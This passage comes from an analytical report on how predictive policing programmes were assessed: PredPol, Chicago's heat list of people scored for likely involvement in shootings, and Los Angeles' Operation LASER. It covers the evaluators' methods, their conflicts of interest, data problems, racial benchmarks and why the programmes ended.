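| What changed? | The police kept the software until 2020 | The analysts' workload proved unsustainable beyond about six months |

NIJ had a stake in the Shreveport trial because it had funded the programme that RAND was evaluating, but it still publicised the null result. In Los Angeles, public research money paid for a trial whose authors stood to gain from a good result.

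The Los Angeles police began using PredPol in 2011, the year the trial started, so the trial did not inform the decision to try it. They stopped in the spring of 2020, after years of local opposition and national criticism over racial bias. In June 2020 Santa Cruz, California, became the first US city to ban predictive policing, and Oakland's city council voted for a ban in January 2021. By then PredPol had become one of the most widely used forecasting products in the country, and outsiders later tested its forecasts in Plainfield, New Jersey. The company changed its name to Geolitica. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, its website claimed that the software helped protect about one in 30 people in the United States.

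## Chicago's list of people likely to shoot or be shot

In 2011 the National Institute of Justice backed two forecasting programmes and had RAND evaluate both, according to the R Street Institute. Shreveport's made predictions about places, while the Chicago police made predictions about people. From 2012 to 2019 the Chicago police scored residents on how likely each was to become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting, over the next 18 months. The first five versions of the model produced the Strategic Subject List, better known as the heat list. The sixth version, the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, replaced the list in January 2019 and sorted people into five tiers of risk.

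RAND studied the first version of the list, the city's inspector general reviewed the last two, and journalists and researchers examined scores that the city published. None of them tested whether the later scores could predict a shooting.

### How the scores were made

The fullest account of the programme is the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The police received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the models and worked on them with the Illinois Institute of Technology (IIT). The police removed the names from their records and sent the rest to IIT, where a research team calculated the scores. The police then matched the scores back to people. This kept the names from the researchers, but it also meant that the police still had no copy of the model in August 2019.

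Version 5 used eight facts about a person. Two were the numbers of times the person had been the victim of a shooting and of an aggravated assault or battery. Three were the numbers of arrests for violence, for illegal weapons and for drugs. The others were age at the latest arrest (younger people scored higher), whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling, and whether police records listed a gang affiliation. Version 6 dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation. It also adjusted scores so that people often arrested together received similar ones, according to the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), which records one session of the 2024 workshop.

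Police gave a score to everyone they had arrested in the previous four years, whatever the offence. By July 2018 they had scored 399,412 people, equivalent to about one in seven of the city's residents. Victims who had never been arrested had no score. Police said this was because arrested people have an identification number in their database and victims do not. A driver arrested for speeding could therefore have a score while someone recovering from a gunshot wound had none. According to RAND, 85 of the 405 people killed in Chicago in the year from March 2013 had no criminal record, so a list drawn from arrests could not have included them.

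Even the highest scores were weak predictions about an individual. People in the top tier of version 6 had a predicted 27 to 35 per cent chance of shooting someone or getting shot within 18 months, so most would do neither. They were also more likely to be victims than shooters. John Hollywood, one of RAND's evaluators, explained at the workshop that Chicago police solve few shootings, so their records identify many more victims than offenders.

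The police nevertheless used the scores against suspects as well as to protect people. In the Custom Notification programme, officers, community members and social service staff visited people at home, warned them that they were likely to be killed or imprisoned, and offered help. Another programme, run with prosecutors, aimed to convict and imprison repeat offenders, and a high score could be one of ten criteria for choosing them. Every police department employee could look up anyone's score, and from March 2015 officers wrote scores into arrest reports.

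### RAND's study of the first list

Version 1 was much simpler and forecast only who would be killed. It drew on research by the sociologist Andrew Papachristos, who had found that people arrested alongside future homicide victims were more likely to be killed. The model counted two kinds of link from the previous five years and gave recent links more weight. A first-degree link was an arrest alongside someone who was later killed. A second-degree link went through one more person, as when police had arrested Ann with Bob, and Bob with a man who was later killed.

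IIT fitted a quadratic curve to these counts, so each further link raised a person's estimated risk by more than the last. For some people with many links, the estimate was thousands of times higher than the general public's risk. RAND thought this was probably an artefact of the curve, and IIT capped the scores at 500.

The police planned to list the 20 highest-scoring people in each district and anyone who reached the cap. A headquarters unit then changed some of the names using its own intelligence. On 26 March 2013 the police sent district commanders a list of 426 people. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, who had also evaluated Shreveport, followed these people for a year and published the results in *Predictions put into practice* (2016).

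The police refused to choose people for the list at random, so RAND had to find a comparison group afterwards. The pool was 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim but were not on the list. Some of them had scores as high as the listed people's, either because their district had more high scorers than places or because the headquarters unit had left them off. For each person $i$, the researchers estimated the probability $p_i$ of being listed, given that person's age, race, score, arrests and earlier contact with police. They then gave each unlisted person a weight:

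$$w_i = \frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}$$

An unlisted person who had an 80 per cent chance of being listed received a weight of four, and one with a 20 per cent chance received a weight of a quarter. The weighted group closely resembled the listed people, although it was statistically equivalent to only about 273 people and its average score was still lower, at 209 against 269. The researchers then adjusted for that difference. They could not adjust for information that the headquarters unit had but the database did not include. If the unit kept people on the list because it had heard of a feud, for example, the listed group was more dangerous from the start.

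| Outcome in the following year | Listed people's risk as a multiple of the comparison group's | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.85 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.71 |
| Arrested for a murder | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.89 |

(The ranges are 95 per cent intervals, calculated from the standard errors in the study.)

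The study found no evidence that listed people were less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or a murder. But the list could have cut their risk of being shot by half, or raised it by half, without producing a statistically significant result. The CEBCP catalogue gives the study the same rating as Shreveport's.

RAND also looked at the city's monthly homicides, which fell by about four when the list was introduced. The researchers reran the calculation as if the list had started in each of the six months before it did, and every one showed a bigger fall, so homicides were already dropping. The test was also unlikely to detect any effect of the list. Only three of the year's 405 homicide victims were on it, so protecting every listed person would have saved three lives, while the monthly total normally varied by about ten. The effect could have been larger only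 if listed people would otherwise have killed many others.

The three deaths also allow a rough check on the scores, which Saunders and colleagues did not set out to evaluate. A death rate of 0.7 per cent is about 50 times that of the city as a whole. The study gives 233 times, but it compares listed people with residents who had no criminal record. If the average score of 269 meant 269 times the general public's risk, the model greatly overestimated the risk. Even allowing for chance with so few deaths, the true multiple was probably below 150.

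The programme had barely started in most of Chicago's 22 police districts. RAND's researchers interviewed commanders or their deputies in all of them and watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders answer for crime in their areas. More than two-thirds of the presentations did not mention the list. Headquarters had given commanders little instruction, and most told officers either to visit the people on the list or to approach anyone on it they happened to see. Only one district sent letters and offered social services. The police were running up to 11 programmes, and the researchers said the list "just got lost" among them, according to Digital Trends.

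The list brought people more attention from the police. People on it were about 50 per cent more likely than the comparison group to have an officer fill in a contact card about them. They were no more likely to be arrested overall, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

That result is based on nine arrests among the listed people and five in the comparison group, so the adjustments account for part of it. RAND also tested five outcomes, and chance could produce one result this strong up to 7 per cent of the time. If the effect is real, the most likely reason is that police looked through the list for suspects after a shooting, as they told RAND. The list might also have provoked people into violence, but RAND saw no other sign of this. RAND could not settle the question with the data because the police had recorded the date of the shooting in only five of the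 nine cases.

If the police's explanation is right, people became suspects because a model had identified them as likely to be murdered. Saunders and colleagues pointed out that no court had yet reviewed the use of predictions to single out people in the community for police scrutiny.

### The moving target

RAND stopped following the listed people in March 2014, and the study came out on 12 August 2016. Five days later, the Chicago Police Department responded with a press release, *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016). The department accepted that the first months had shown no benefit but called the findings outdated because it was now using version 5, which it said was "more than 3 times as accurate", with version 6 to follow.

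The press release was partly fair. Version 5 used quite different inputs, and RAND had studied how police used the predictions rather than whether they were accurate. Hollywood agreed that the list might have improved, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. But the press release described the study as a review of the home visits, which RAND had found in only one district and which covered less than 5 per cent of the people listed. It also relied on "repeated quantitative evaluations" of the model, although the Chicago Office of Inspector General later found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5.

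In 2015 the developers at IIT reported that 29 per cent of the 400 people with the highest scores had been involved in gun violence within 18 months. This kind of figure can mislead even when an outsider calculates it, because "involved" can include being arrested for a shooting. If detectives look for suspects on the list, more of the people on it will be arrested, and the forecast will seem more accurate than it is. Those arrests also raise the same people's scores in the next version, which creates a feedback loop.

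Counting only the people who are shot avoids most of this problem, since being shot does not depend on whom the police suspect. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022) did this using the Chicago police's arrest and victim records on almost 644,000 people. Of the 500 people its model ranked highest, 13 per cent were shot in the following 18 months. The idea behind the list was therefore workable, at least for predicting victims.

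An evaluation should also have compared the scores with officers' own predictions, just as the Los Angeles trial compared an algorithm with an analyst. In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe and George Kikuchi of the city's police asked officers and analysts to name the people most likely to do serious harm, and an algorithm did significantly better than either group, according to the National Academies. Nobody ran such a test in Chicago, so the scores, even if poor, may have been better than commanders' hunches.

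Software often changes faster than researchers can study it, but Chicago's then stopped changing. IIT last calculated the version 5 scores in August 2016, the month of the press release, and the police used those scores until version 6 replaced them on 9 January 2019. An 18-month forecast made in August 2016 ran until February 2018. For the next eleven months, the police could have counted how many of the highest scorers had been shot.

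A federal grant was meant to pay for a quantitative evaluation of versions 5 and 6 of the list, and the police had invited RAND to do it. In *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, his slides for the 2024 workshop, Hollywood explains that the police stopped work on version 6 and had RAND evaluate the city's real-time crime centres instead. These are rooms from which staff in each district follow events and decide how to respond. RAND's evaluation, *Real-Time Crime Centers in Chicago* (Agniel, Woods and colleagues, 2019), came out on 3 December 2019, a month after the scoring programme ended.

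The National Institute of Justice had appointed RAND for the first study, and the police could not prevent its unwelcome result. For the second, the police chose the evaluator and, in the end, what it evaluated. A funder could have prevented this by requiring the police to give RAND a dated copy of every set of scores. RAND could then have checked each version against later shootings, even after the police had replaced it.

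### The inspector general's advisory

The Chicago Office of Inspector General reviewed versions 5 and 6 using interviews and the police's internal dashboards, arrest reports, directives, training material and grant documents. It judged the scores unreliable, by which it meant unfit for daily police use, but did not test them statistically.

The main problem with the scores was their age. Because nobody updated them for nearly two and a half years, a person first arrested in 2017 had no score, and a person last arrested in 2013 still had one in 2018. Somebody shot in late 2016 kept the same score. This is a serious flaw in a system meant to prevent shootings, which often follow a quarrel that is only days old. The inspector general also found crimes dated after the supposed offender's death, missing ages, and people with more weapons incidents in the past four years than in the past ten. These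 errors affected only a small percentage of people.

Few police officers knew what a score meant. The only training material for commanders described version 3 and included an input that version 5 no longer used. Two commanders knew of no formal training. The police had confirmed 64,947 of the 398,684 people with scores (16.3 per cent) as gang members, but one commander estimated that about 95 per cent were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought that all of them were. An officer who believed this could mistake a score that came from a speeding arrest for a sign of gang membership.

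The police said in a press release that no version of the model used "which gang he or she is a member of", but gang affiliation was one of version 5's inputs. Both statements can be true if the model used whether a person was in a gang but not which gang, though few readers would have understood that.

Outside agencies could see the scores, although senior police staff told the inspector general that none could. The county sheriff's office had access under a 2015 agreement and used the scores in its own anti-violence programmes. Emails to the mayor's office about shootings sometimes included whether the victim or offender had a score, and the police sometimes sent prosecutors records that included defendants' scores. Any agency that could read arrest reports could also see the scores. Staff at the outside agencies said they had received no guidance on how to use the scores, and the police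 did not monitor how anyone inside or outside the department used them.

The most serious finding was that an arrest without a conviction could increase a person's punishment in a later case. The model counted an arrest even if police released the person without charge or a jury acquitted them. A high score could lead to a home visit, and under police rules a person who had received one could face harsher charges after a later arrest.

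The inspector general recommended treating arrests with and without convictions differently, but accepted that courts are slow and that waiting for verdicts would delay the scores. An arrest may help to predict that someone will be shot even if the person did nothing wrong, so removing it could make the forecast worse at finding people in danger. Whether it should count depends mostly on how the score is used, and Chicago used the same score for both offers of help and invasive interventions. As Saunders and colleagues noted, wrongly flagging someone does little harm if the result is a cheap and benign offer of help, but a great deal if the result is invasive.

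### What the public could learn from the scores

The city published a set of version 5 scores, without names, on its data portal, and the police later put version 6 tiers on their website. Before these releases, outsiders had to guess at basic facts such as the list's size. In June 2017 Upturn (2017) recalled that advocates had spent years asking whether it contained 426 people, 1,400 or 30,000. The answer depended on whether "the list" meant everyone with a score, nearly 400,000 people, or the much smaller group whom police analysts picked for visits.

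Freddy Martinez of Lucy Parsons Labs told the workshop that public records requests and analysis had shown that the list eventually included almost half of all young Black men in the city. The National Academies proceedings cite a 2017 article by the journalists Kunichoff and Sier for this figure. A score showed only that police had arrested the person in the previous four years, not that the model rated the person as dangerous. The inspector general confirmed that the racial make-up of the people scored matched that of the people arrested.

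The figure is therefore evidence about arrests in Chicago more than about the algorithm. The police were right that the model did not use race, but the list looked even-handed only when compared with arrests. It also mattered who had a score, even a low one, because any officer could see it and some believed that everyone with a score was in a gang.

The public scores could correct that belief, and the inspector general used the portal's data in its own review. The scores showed the programme's reach, but outsiders could not check the forecasts because, without names, they could not match the scores to later shootings. The data also did not show whom police had visited, stopped or prosecuted as a result of the scores. Only people with access to police records could assess the programme's accuracy and effects.

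### Who assessed the list, and why it ended

| | RAND | Inspector general | Journalists and researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the assessor? | The National Institute of Justice for version 1; the police for later versions | Nobody outside the office | Nobody |
| Who paid? | Federal grants, which also paid for the programme | The city | Their own organisations |
| What data could it see? | Named records of arrests, police contacts and victims; interviews and meetings | Internal dashboards, arrest reports, directives and emails; interviews | Scores without names; public records |
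| Who could read the result? | At first, mainly journal subscribers; police and the press publicised their own accounts | Anyone | Anyone |
| What changed? | The police said they had already replaced the model | Advice on closing the programme, after it had closed | Criticism that may have helped to end it |

The police told the inspector general in August 2019 that they would end the programme, and did so on 1 November. The advisory came out on 23 January 2020, so its publication cannot have been the cause, although the review was under way by the spring of 2019 and the police knew about it. A simpler explanation is that the federal grant ran out on 30 September 2019, and the police had no plan to pay for the work themselves and no copy of the model. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who spoke at the workshop, gave much of the credit for ending it to community organising.

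The inspector general advised the police to delete the scores from their databases, remove them from written orders, and stop outside agencies from seeing them. It also asked them to find out whether the methods officers used instead could accurately identify people at risk. Police continued the home visits, choosing people in other ways, and the rule allowing harsher charges after a visit still applied.

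## Los Angeles: the inspector general's review of two police programmes

The Los Angeles police also kept a list of people they expected to be violent, which the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General examined in its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). The review covered Operation LASER, which singled out both people and places, and PredPol, which had gone from its founders' trials to daily use across the city. It is the fullest account of how either programme worked from day to day. Chicago's inspector general published after the police had shut their programme down, but the Los Angeles review came out in March 2019, when the police were still running most of what it covered.

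### Points for people, zones for places

LASER stands for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration. Its designers likened it to laser surgery, with officers removing violent offenders from a neighbourhood as a surgeon removes a tumour. The police started it in September 2011 in Newton, an area of about 150,000 people where they counted 44 active gangs. They began extending it in 2015, and by 2018 it covered 16 of the city's 21 police areas.

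Crime analysts in each area read arrest reports, crime reports and the cards officers filled in after questioning people on the street. When someone's name came up in connection with violence or a gun, the analyst gave that person points.

| Fact about the person | Points at first | Points from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 | 5 |
| On parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Guns | 5 for any earlier arrest with a handgun | 5 for each gun incident in the last two years |
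| Violence | 5 for any violent crime on record | 5 for each violent-crime arrest in the last two years |
| "Quality police contacts" in the last two years | 1 each | 1 each |

The 12 people with the most points in an area went on its list of "chronic offenders", with others in reserve. Analysts then used software from Palantir, a data company, to compile a bulletin with each person's photograph, address, car, arrests and recent police contacts. The area's commander assigned officers to send the people listed a letter, knock on their door, or check their compliance with parole. The approved bulletin included a warning, cleared by city lawyers, that being listed did not give officers legal grounds to stop someone.

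Five "quality" police contacts counted for as much as a violent crime, but no document defined "quality". Police staff told the inspector general that it meant a card about an incident involving a gun. In CBS News' *LAPD not giving up on data-driven policing*, Jamie Garcia, a volunteer with the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, said that every card earned a point, so people whom officers had been told to find and stop could never get off the list. The points in the database fit Garcia's account better, at least for some areas. Several people had between 20 and 45 contacts, and it is hard to believe that officers met anyone 45 times in two years over incidents involving guns.

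To choose places, analysts mapped gun crime and drew boxes around the densest clusters, mostly on busy commercial streets. The city had 40 of these zones in December 2018, each meant to last at least nine months. Officers went there between radio calls and looked for "anchor points", such as a liquor store or a park, that seemed to draw the crime. Analysts chose both the people and the zones, using the software only to search and map.

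Twice a day, PredPol's software automatically selected boxes in each area for the next 12 hours, using ten years of crime records. By 2019 the police used it only for car theft and theft from cars.

### An evaluator on the design team

The Bureau of Justice Assistance, a federal agency, paid for LASER with grants of $499,959 and $400,000. The bureau required every police force in its scheme to choose a research partner, and Los Angeles chose Justice & Security Strategies (JSS), a consulting firm led by the criminologist Craig Uchida. JSS helped to select Newton, design the programme and set the points, and then measured the results. By September 2018 the police had paid it $413,141.57, or 46 per cent of the grant money spent by then.

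The first evaluation, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *The Los Angeles Smart Policing Initiative*, has ten authors. Two worked for JSS, seven worked for the Los Angeles police, and the tenth was an academic who advised the bureau on the grant scheme. The evaluation used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to monthly crime counts from before a programme starts and tests whether the trend changes afterwards. It had 68 months of data from before LASER began and only ten from after.

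Violent crime in Newton fell by about 5.4 crimes a month beyond the earlier trend. Gun crime, which LASER was meant to reduce, did not fall by a statistically significant amount, although the authors expected it would by the end of 2012. Homicide fell by an extra 22.6 per cent a month. At that rate, more than 90 per cent of homicides would be eliminated within ten months, which is hard to reconcile with the 16 homicides Newton had in 2012.

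In the main text, the researchers call the absence of similar declines in other areas "strong evidence" for LASER. In a footnote, they report that four trends elsewhere did resemble Newton's, and that they judged each one a statistical artefact. They may well have been right, because if they tested all eight of their crime measures in all 18 other areas, chance alone would produce about four significant falls. But they had designed the programme themselves, and they did not publish enough for a reader to check their judgement.

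JSS was much less cautious in January 2018, when it wrote that LASER had "succeeded in reducing homicides in Newton by 56%". The figure compares 36 killings in 2011 with 16 in 2012. A fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but gang killings often provoke others, so the yearly count can vary widely. The comparison also has no control group. The inspector general knew of no study of LASER after 2012 or in any other area. By then the police had extended the programme to 15 more areas, based on evidence from ten months in Newton.

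A later JSS study, Uchida and Swatt's *Operation LASER and the Effectiveness of Hotspot Patrol* (2013), compared small districts inside Newton with districts elsewhere. In the parts of Newton that had only the list, gun crime fell by 2 per cent, which was not statistically significant, according to the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's catalogue. In the hot spots, which had the list and about 55 extra hours of patrol a week, it fell by a further 7.2 per cent a month, according to the Center's *Neighborhood* entry. The extra patrols may therefore have caused the whole reduction, or the list may have helped only where there were patrols to act on it. No district had the patrols without the list, so the study could not separate these explanations, and the police expanded both together.

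### How campaigners obtained a review

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition requested records about LASER in 2017 and 2018 and sued when the police largely ignored its requests. In May 2018 it published *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, a report based on the documents it had obtained and on residents' testimony. According to The Intercept (2018), the report's central charge was that the programmes formed a "racist feedback loop" in which police resources kept going to neighbourhoods with a long history of heavy policing. The coalition wanted an official audit and the abolition of the programmes. A MoveOn petition, *LAPD Must Rescind Predictive Policing programs PredPol and Operation LASER Immediately!*, demanded both.

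The Police Commission, the five-civilian board that oversees the department, held a special meeting on 24 July 2018 at which the coalition and the American Civil Liberties Union spoke. On 14 August it voted unanimously for a review. According to Courthouse News' *LAPD Officials Promise Review of Tech-Based Policing Methods*, Commissioner Shane Murphy Goldsmith said the audit would examine how well the programmes worked and what they had done to communities of colour. Another commissioner, Cynthia McClain-Hill, already thought the police should drop the bulletins.

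The inspector general works for the commission, not the chief, so the police could not choose the assessor or withhold the result. The commission, however, had a link to PredPol's company. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD changing controversial program that uses data* reports that the non-profit organisation of one commissioner, Sandra Figueroa-Villa, accepted $7,500 from the company in 2014, when the firm hoped to expand within the department. She did not disclose this at earlier meetings and recused herself only in October 2019.

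### What the inspector general found about the list

Mark Smith, the inspector general, and his staff asked the department for every document on the programmes. They received two documents on LASER's list, along with some slide presentations. Neither document defined a violent crime or a gang member, or explained what to do about an arrest that led to no conviction. One stated that stops of people on the list should be constitutional and legal "in many situations".

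The staff then visited eight areas, two in each of the city's four bureaus. Five areas took names from officers by word of mouth, and two did not use the points. Three included people whose only arrests were for property crime. Four sent people a letter about their selection. In one area patrol officers had orders to try to contact the people on the list every day, while two areas did nothing further after making the list. Newton, where LASER began, had kept only four bulletins and said it had given none of them to officers.

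Some staff had good reasons for departing from the rules. A few had stopped circulating bulletins because residents objected, and an area with many burglaries might sensibly track burglars. But a citywide average is of little use for assessing a programme that differs this much between areas, even if the crime data are perfect.

The database held 637 people when the police suspended it in August 2018. Of these, 234 were marked as active and 112 had zero points. Only 255 had scores broken down by type, and of those, 44 per cent had at most one arrest for violence and about half had no gun arrest. These figures show that the department could not justify its choices from its own files, but they do not prove that the police had picked harmless people. The inspector general estimated arrests by dividing the points by five, which may understate some records. Under the 2017 rules analysts counted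 only the last two years, and under the earlier rules a person with six violent crimes earned the same five points as a person with one.

Each person's file also had room for updates, and the staff read and classified all 2,250 of them.

| Type of update | Share of updates | What the staff could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 34% | Usually not whether LASER led to it |
| Attempt to find the person or check on parole | 20% | Officers failed to find the person in about 70% of cases |
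| Traffic or pedestrian stop | 14% | Usually not whether LASER led to it |
| News, such as a release from custody | 10% | No police action |
| Surveillance | 9% | Officers failed to find the person in about 71% of cases |
| Letter | 7% | A direct result of LASER |

Almost 30 per cent of the people had no updates. The staff also found one complaint and one lower-level use of force that appeared to arise from the programme. They concluded that its direct effect on most people seemed limited.

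That conclusion depends on officers having entered what they did. Areas that had dropped the points or the bulletins may well have stopped entering updates too. The inspector general also could not compare stops before and after a person was listed, as RAND could with Chicago's dated list, because Los Angeles staff ticked and unticked a box without recording when a person joined or left the list.

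With dates and a points system that every area followed, the list could have been evaluated. Each area had 12 places, so the people ranked twelfth and thirteenth would have had nearly the same points, but only the twelfth would have received the extra police attention. Comparing many such pairs would have given a fair estimate of the list's effect on people.

MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime* reports that Garcia was disappointed that the review left out the human and civil rights impact and ignored the programme's possible victims. The criticism is largely fair, because although the staff looked up complaints and force, the methods they describe include no interviews with people on the list. The commission had also asked them to look at Elucd, a company that uses phone advertisements to survey residents about safety and trust in the police. The department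 had no contract with Elucd and the company did not share its data, so the review has no measure of trust.

### Patrol time that nobody could rely on

LASER's figures for patrol time came mostly from satellite trackers in police cars, which logged 138,498 hours in the zones during 2018. More than half of that came from cars marked as out of service. The police counted parked cars on purpose, because an empty patrol car may also deter crime. But in three areas the police had drawn a zone around a police building, so every car in its car park added to the patrol time. These cars accounted for up to about a third of the city's total.

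After removing them and the other out-of-service hours, the staff counted 4.6 hours a day for each zone. Officers spent about 39 per cent of that time answering calls, which they would have done anyway. Stops and extra patrols, the activity most likely to result from LASER, took up about half an hour a day.

Violent crime in the zones fell by 5 per cent from 2017 to 2018, while crime outside the zones in the same areas fell by 4 per cent. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven areas and the same or worse in six, about what chance would produce. In the last quarter of 2018, patrol time was 17 per cent lower than a year earlier and violent crime was 9 per cent lower. The zones also covered places with unusually high crime, where counts tend to fall without any intervention, so even a consistent fall would have been weak evidence of an effect.

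Two systems recorded the time officers spent in PredPol boxes. The department's own dashboard relied on officers entering a code when they reached a box and another when they left, while PredPol's system used the trackers. In Devonshire, the dashboard showed 3,877 hours for the year and PredPol's system showed 901. In Harbor, they showed 9 hours and 373. The dashboard would overstate the time if an officer forgot to log out and understate it if an officer never logged in. The trackers also recorded visits of more than ten hours to several boxes when the officers were elsewhere according to their logs, and the two boxes with the most recorded time both contained police buildings.

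The staff gave up comparing patrol time with crime by area and examined one month of tracker data instead. In January 2019 police cars made 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes. About 74 per cent of the visits lasted less than a minute, so most were probably cars driving past. The inspector general took this as a sign that PredPol had little effect on residents, and for most of the boxes this was probably right. But the data did not show what officers did on the 1,321 visits that lasted more than ten minutes, which would affect residents most.

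Such short visits also make it unlikely that PredPol had much effect on crime. The month's 1,293 hours come to about two hours a day in each area, whereas officers in the founders' trials spent about ten. Even by the founders' estimate of how much crime a minute of patrol prevents, two hours a day would prevent less than one crime a week in each area, far too few to detect in the crime figures. The department's dashboard showed 41 per cent more patrol time and 3 per cent less vehicle crime in 2018 than in 2017, but the patrol times were too unreliable to attribute the fall to PredPol.

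### Comparing the list with arrests

LASER's database did not record race, so the inspector general's staff looked up the race of each active person. They found that 84 per cent were Latino or Black, and compared the list with 82,808 arrests for homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault between 2012 and 2018. The racial shares in the two groups were close, and the inspector general did not report any over-representation by race. The coalition's 2018 report included figures for all arrests and for pedestrian stops, which allow a wider comparison.

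| | Active list, 2018 | Arrests for serious violence, 2012–18 | All arrests, 2012–14 | Pedestrian stops, 2012–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latino | 53% | 49% | 44% | 46% |
| Black | 31% | 34% | 28% | 33% |
| White | 15% | 12% | 18% | 17% |

The list would have looked even-handed compared with any of these records of police activity, but Black people's share of it was more than three times their 9 per cent share of the city's population.

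Arrests are a disputed benchmark because they reflect any bias in whom the police arrest. Suppose 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods commit a serious assault, but the police patrol the first more heavily and arrest 40 people there and 20 in the second. If they then choose 12 people for a list in proportion to arrests, eight will come from the first neighbourhood and four from the second. The list matches the arrests exactly, yet the first neighbourhood has twice as many people on it despite having the same number of offenders. Comparing the list with arrests can show whether the analysts added a bias of their own when they chose from the people arrested, but not whether the arrests were fair.

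There is still a good reason to compare the list with arrests rather than with the population. LASER was meant to find violent offenders, and residents include children and many adults who will never hurt anyone. If violence is more common in some neighbourhoods, because of poverty or gangs for example, an accurate list will not match the population. The inspector general also chose arrests for serious violence, which victims usually report and over which police have less discretion than they do over drugs. The department made a similar argument about arrests in general in ABC7's *LAPD challenges report suggesting racial disparity in arrest numbers* (2023), noting that Black and Latino residents were also over-represented among victims and reported offenders. Victims' descriptions of offenders would have been a better benchmark than arrests, because they do not depend on whom police catch.

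The comparison had two further weaknesses. Arrests for violence are a suitable benchmark for the programme as designed, but some areas listed people with only property crimes. Every area also had 12 places on its list regardless of its level of violence, so there was no reason to expect the racial makeup of the citywide list to match that of citywide arrests. A fair test would have compared each area's list with that area's arrests, because Black people could be overrepresented on some lists and underrepresented on others even if the citywide figures matched.

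A year later, the same office used a different benchmark, comparing the stops that officers made in 2019 with the city's population. It reported a disparity, with Black people making up 27 per cent of those stopped, according to LAist's *Watchdog's Report Finds Racial Disparities In LAPD Traffic Stops*. Population may be the better benchmark for stops, since anyone can be out on the street, but an assessor who gives both comparisons shows readers how much the result depends on the benchmark.

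MyNewsLA reported another objection that members of the coalition made at the hearings. When the department pointed out that its data did not use race, they replied that gang labels and parole status served as proxies for it, because Black and Latino people make up such a large share of both groups. The inspector general's comparison could not settle this, because it did not examine which points had put people on the list.

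### The recommendations and the end of both programmes

The inspector general asked for written rules that the commission would approve. If the police kept any list of people, he wanted them to tell each person on it, offer an appeal, set out how people could be removed, limit how often officers could contact them, and stop requiring a minimum number of names. He wanted the database to record each person's race and when and why they were added. He asked the police to keep their own buildings out of the zones, resolve the conflict between the two sets of PredPol hours, and publish regular figures. Smith also recommended that the department obtain independent evaluations of what the programmes achieved, so he evidently did not regard his own review as one.

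Michel Moore, the police chief, welcomed the findings at the commission's hearing on 12 March 2019 but maintained that data-driven strategies made the city safer. Many people in the room learned only then that the police had suspended the list seven months earlier. Garcia told MuckRock that she had not known about the suspension. Moore said at the hearing that the police had suspended the list because there were too many inconsistencies and continuing would have damaged public trust.

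Moore ended the list for good in a memo dated 5 April. He told the commission on 9 April that the list "did not bear the types of results" that would justify keeping it despite criticism and doubts about its fairness, MyNewsLA reported. He wanted to keep the place-based work and explore smaller hot spots of 500 by 500 feet, the size of a PredPol box. Commissioner Dale Bonner asked why the department could not pause PredPol until somebody had evaluated it, and compared Moore's approach to "working on your car as it drives down the highway", according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*. Moore replied that losing PredPol would put officers at a disadvantage. Graduate students from the University of California, Los Angeles, also asked the commission to reject the research behind PredPol because a co-founder of the company had written it.

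The next day the police ended the rest of LASER, including the zones. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019) quotes the department's spokesman as saying of the data, "It was inconsistent." Moore had just told the commission that the programmes had brought the lowest crime rates in years, but the review did not support that claim.

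The department used PredPol for another year. In October 2019 it promised a manual, a unit to oversee its data programmes, and periodic public reports. It also announced that officers would stop logging their time in the boxes. This removed one of the two conflicting measures but did not show that the other was accurate. The commission voted three to none to accept the changes and asked the inspector general to keep monitoring PredPol.

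The department dropped PredPol in a memo of 15 April 2020, citing the city's finances during the pandemic. Moore said that the software would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). A year earlier the inspector general had reported that the company was supplying it free. These accounts could both be true if the free arrangement was ending, and the memo did mention a freeze on new contracts. Hamid Khan of the coalition told BuzzFeed News that community organising was the real reason. The timing favours the department's account, since PredPol had survived the review, several stormy hearings and a letter from more than 400 academics. But the lack of evidence that the software worked would have made it easier to cut.

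The campaign's effect on LASER is clearer. The police suspended the list within weeks of the July 2018 meeting, before the inspector general had begun work, and they ended the whole programme four weeks after the findings came out.

### Two assessors compared

| | JSS | Inspector general |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the assessor? | The police, under a federal grant that required a research partner | The civilian Police Commission, after campaigners asked for a review |
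| Who paid? | The federal grants that also paid for LASER | The city |
| What data could it see? | Crime reports by month and district; officers' own records of extra patrol time | The list's database, surviving bulletins, both sets of patrol times, and staff in eight areas; no dates for when people joined the list |
| Who could read the result? | Anyone, for the first evaluation; mainly journal subscribers, for the second | Anyone |
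| What changed? | The police extended LASER to 15 more areas | The police ended LASER within a month and kept PredPol for another year |

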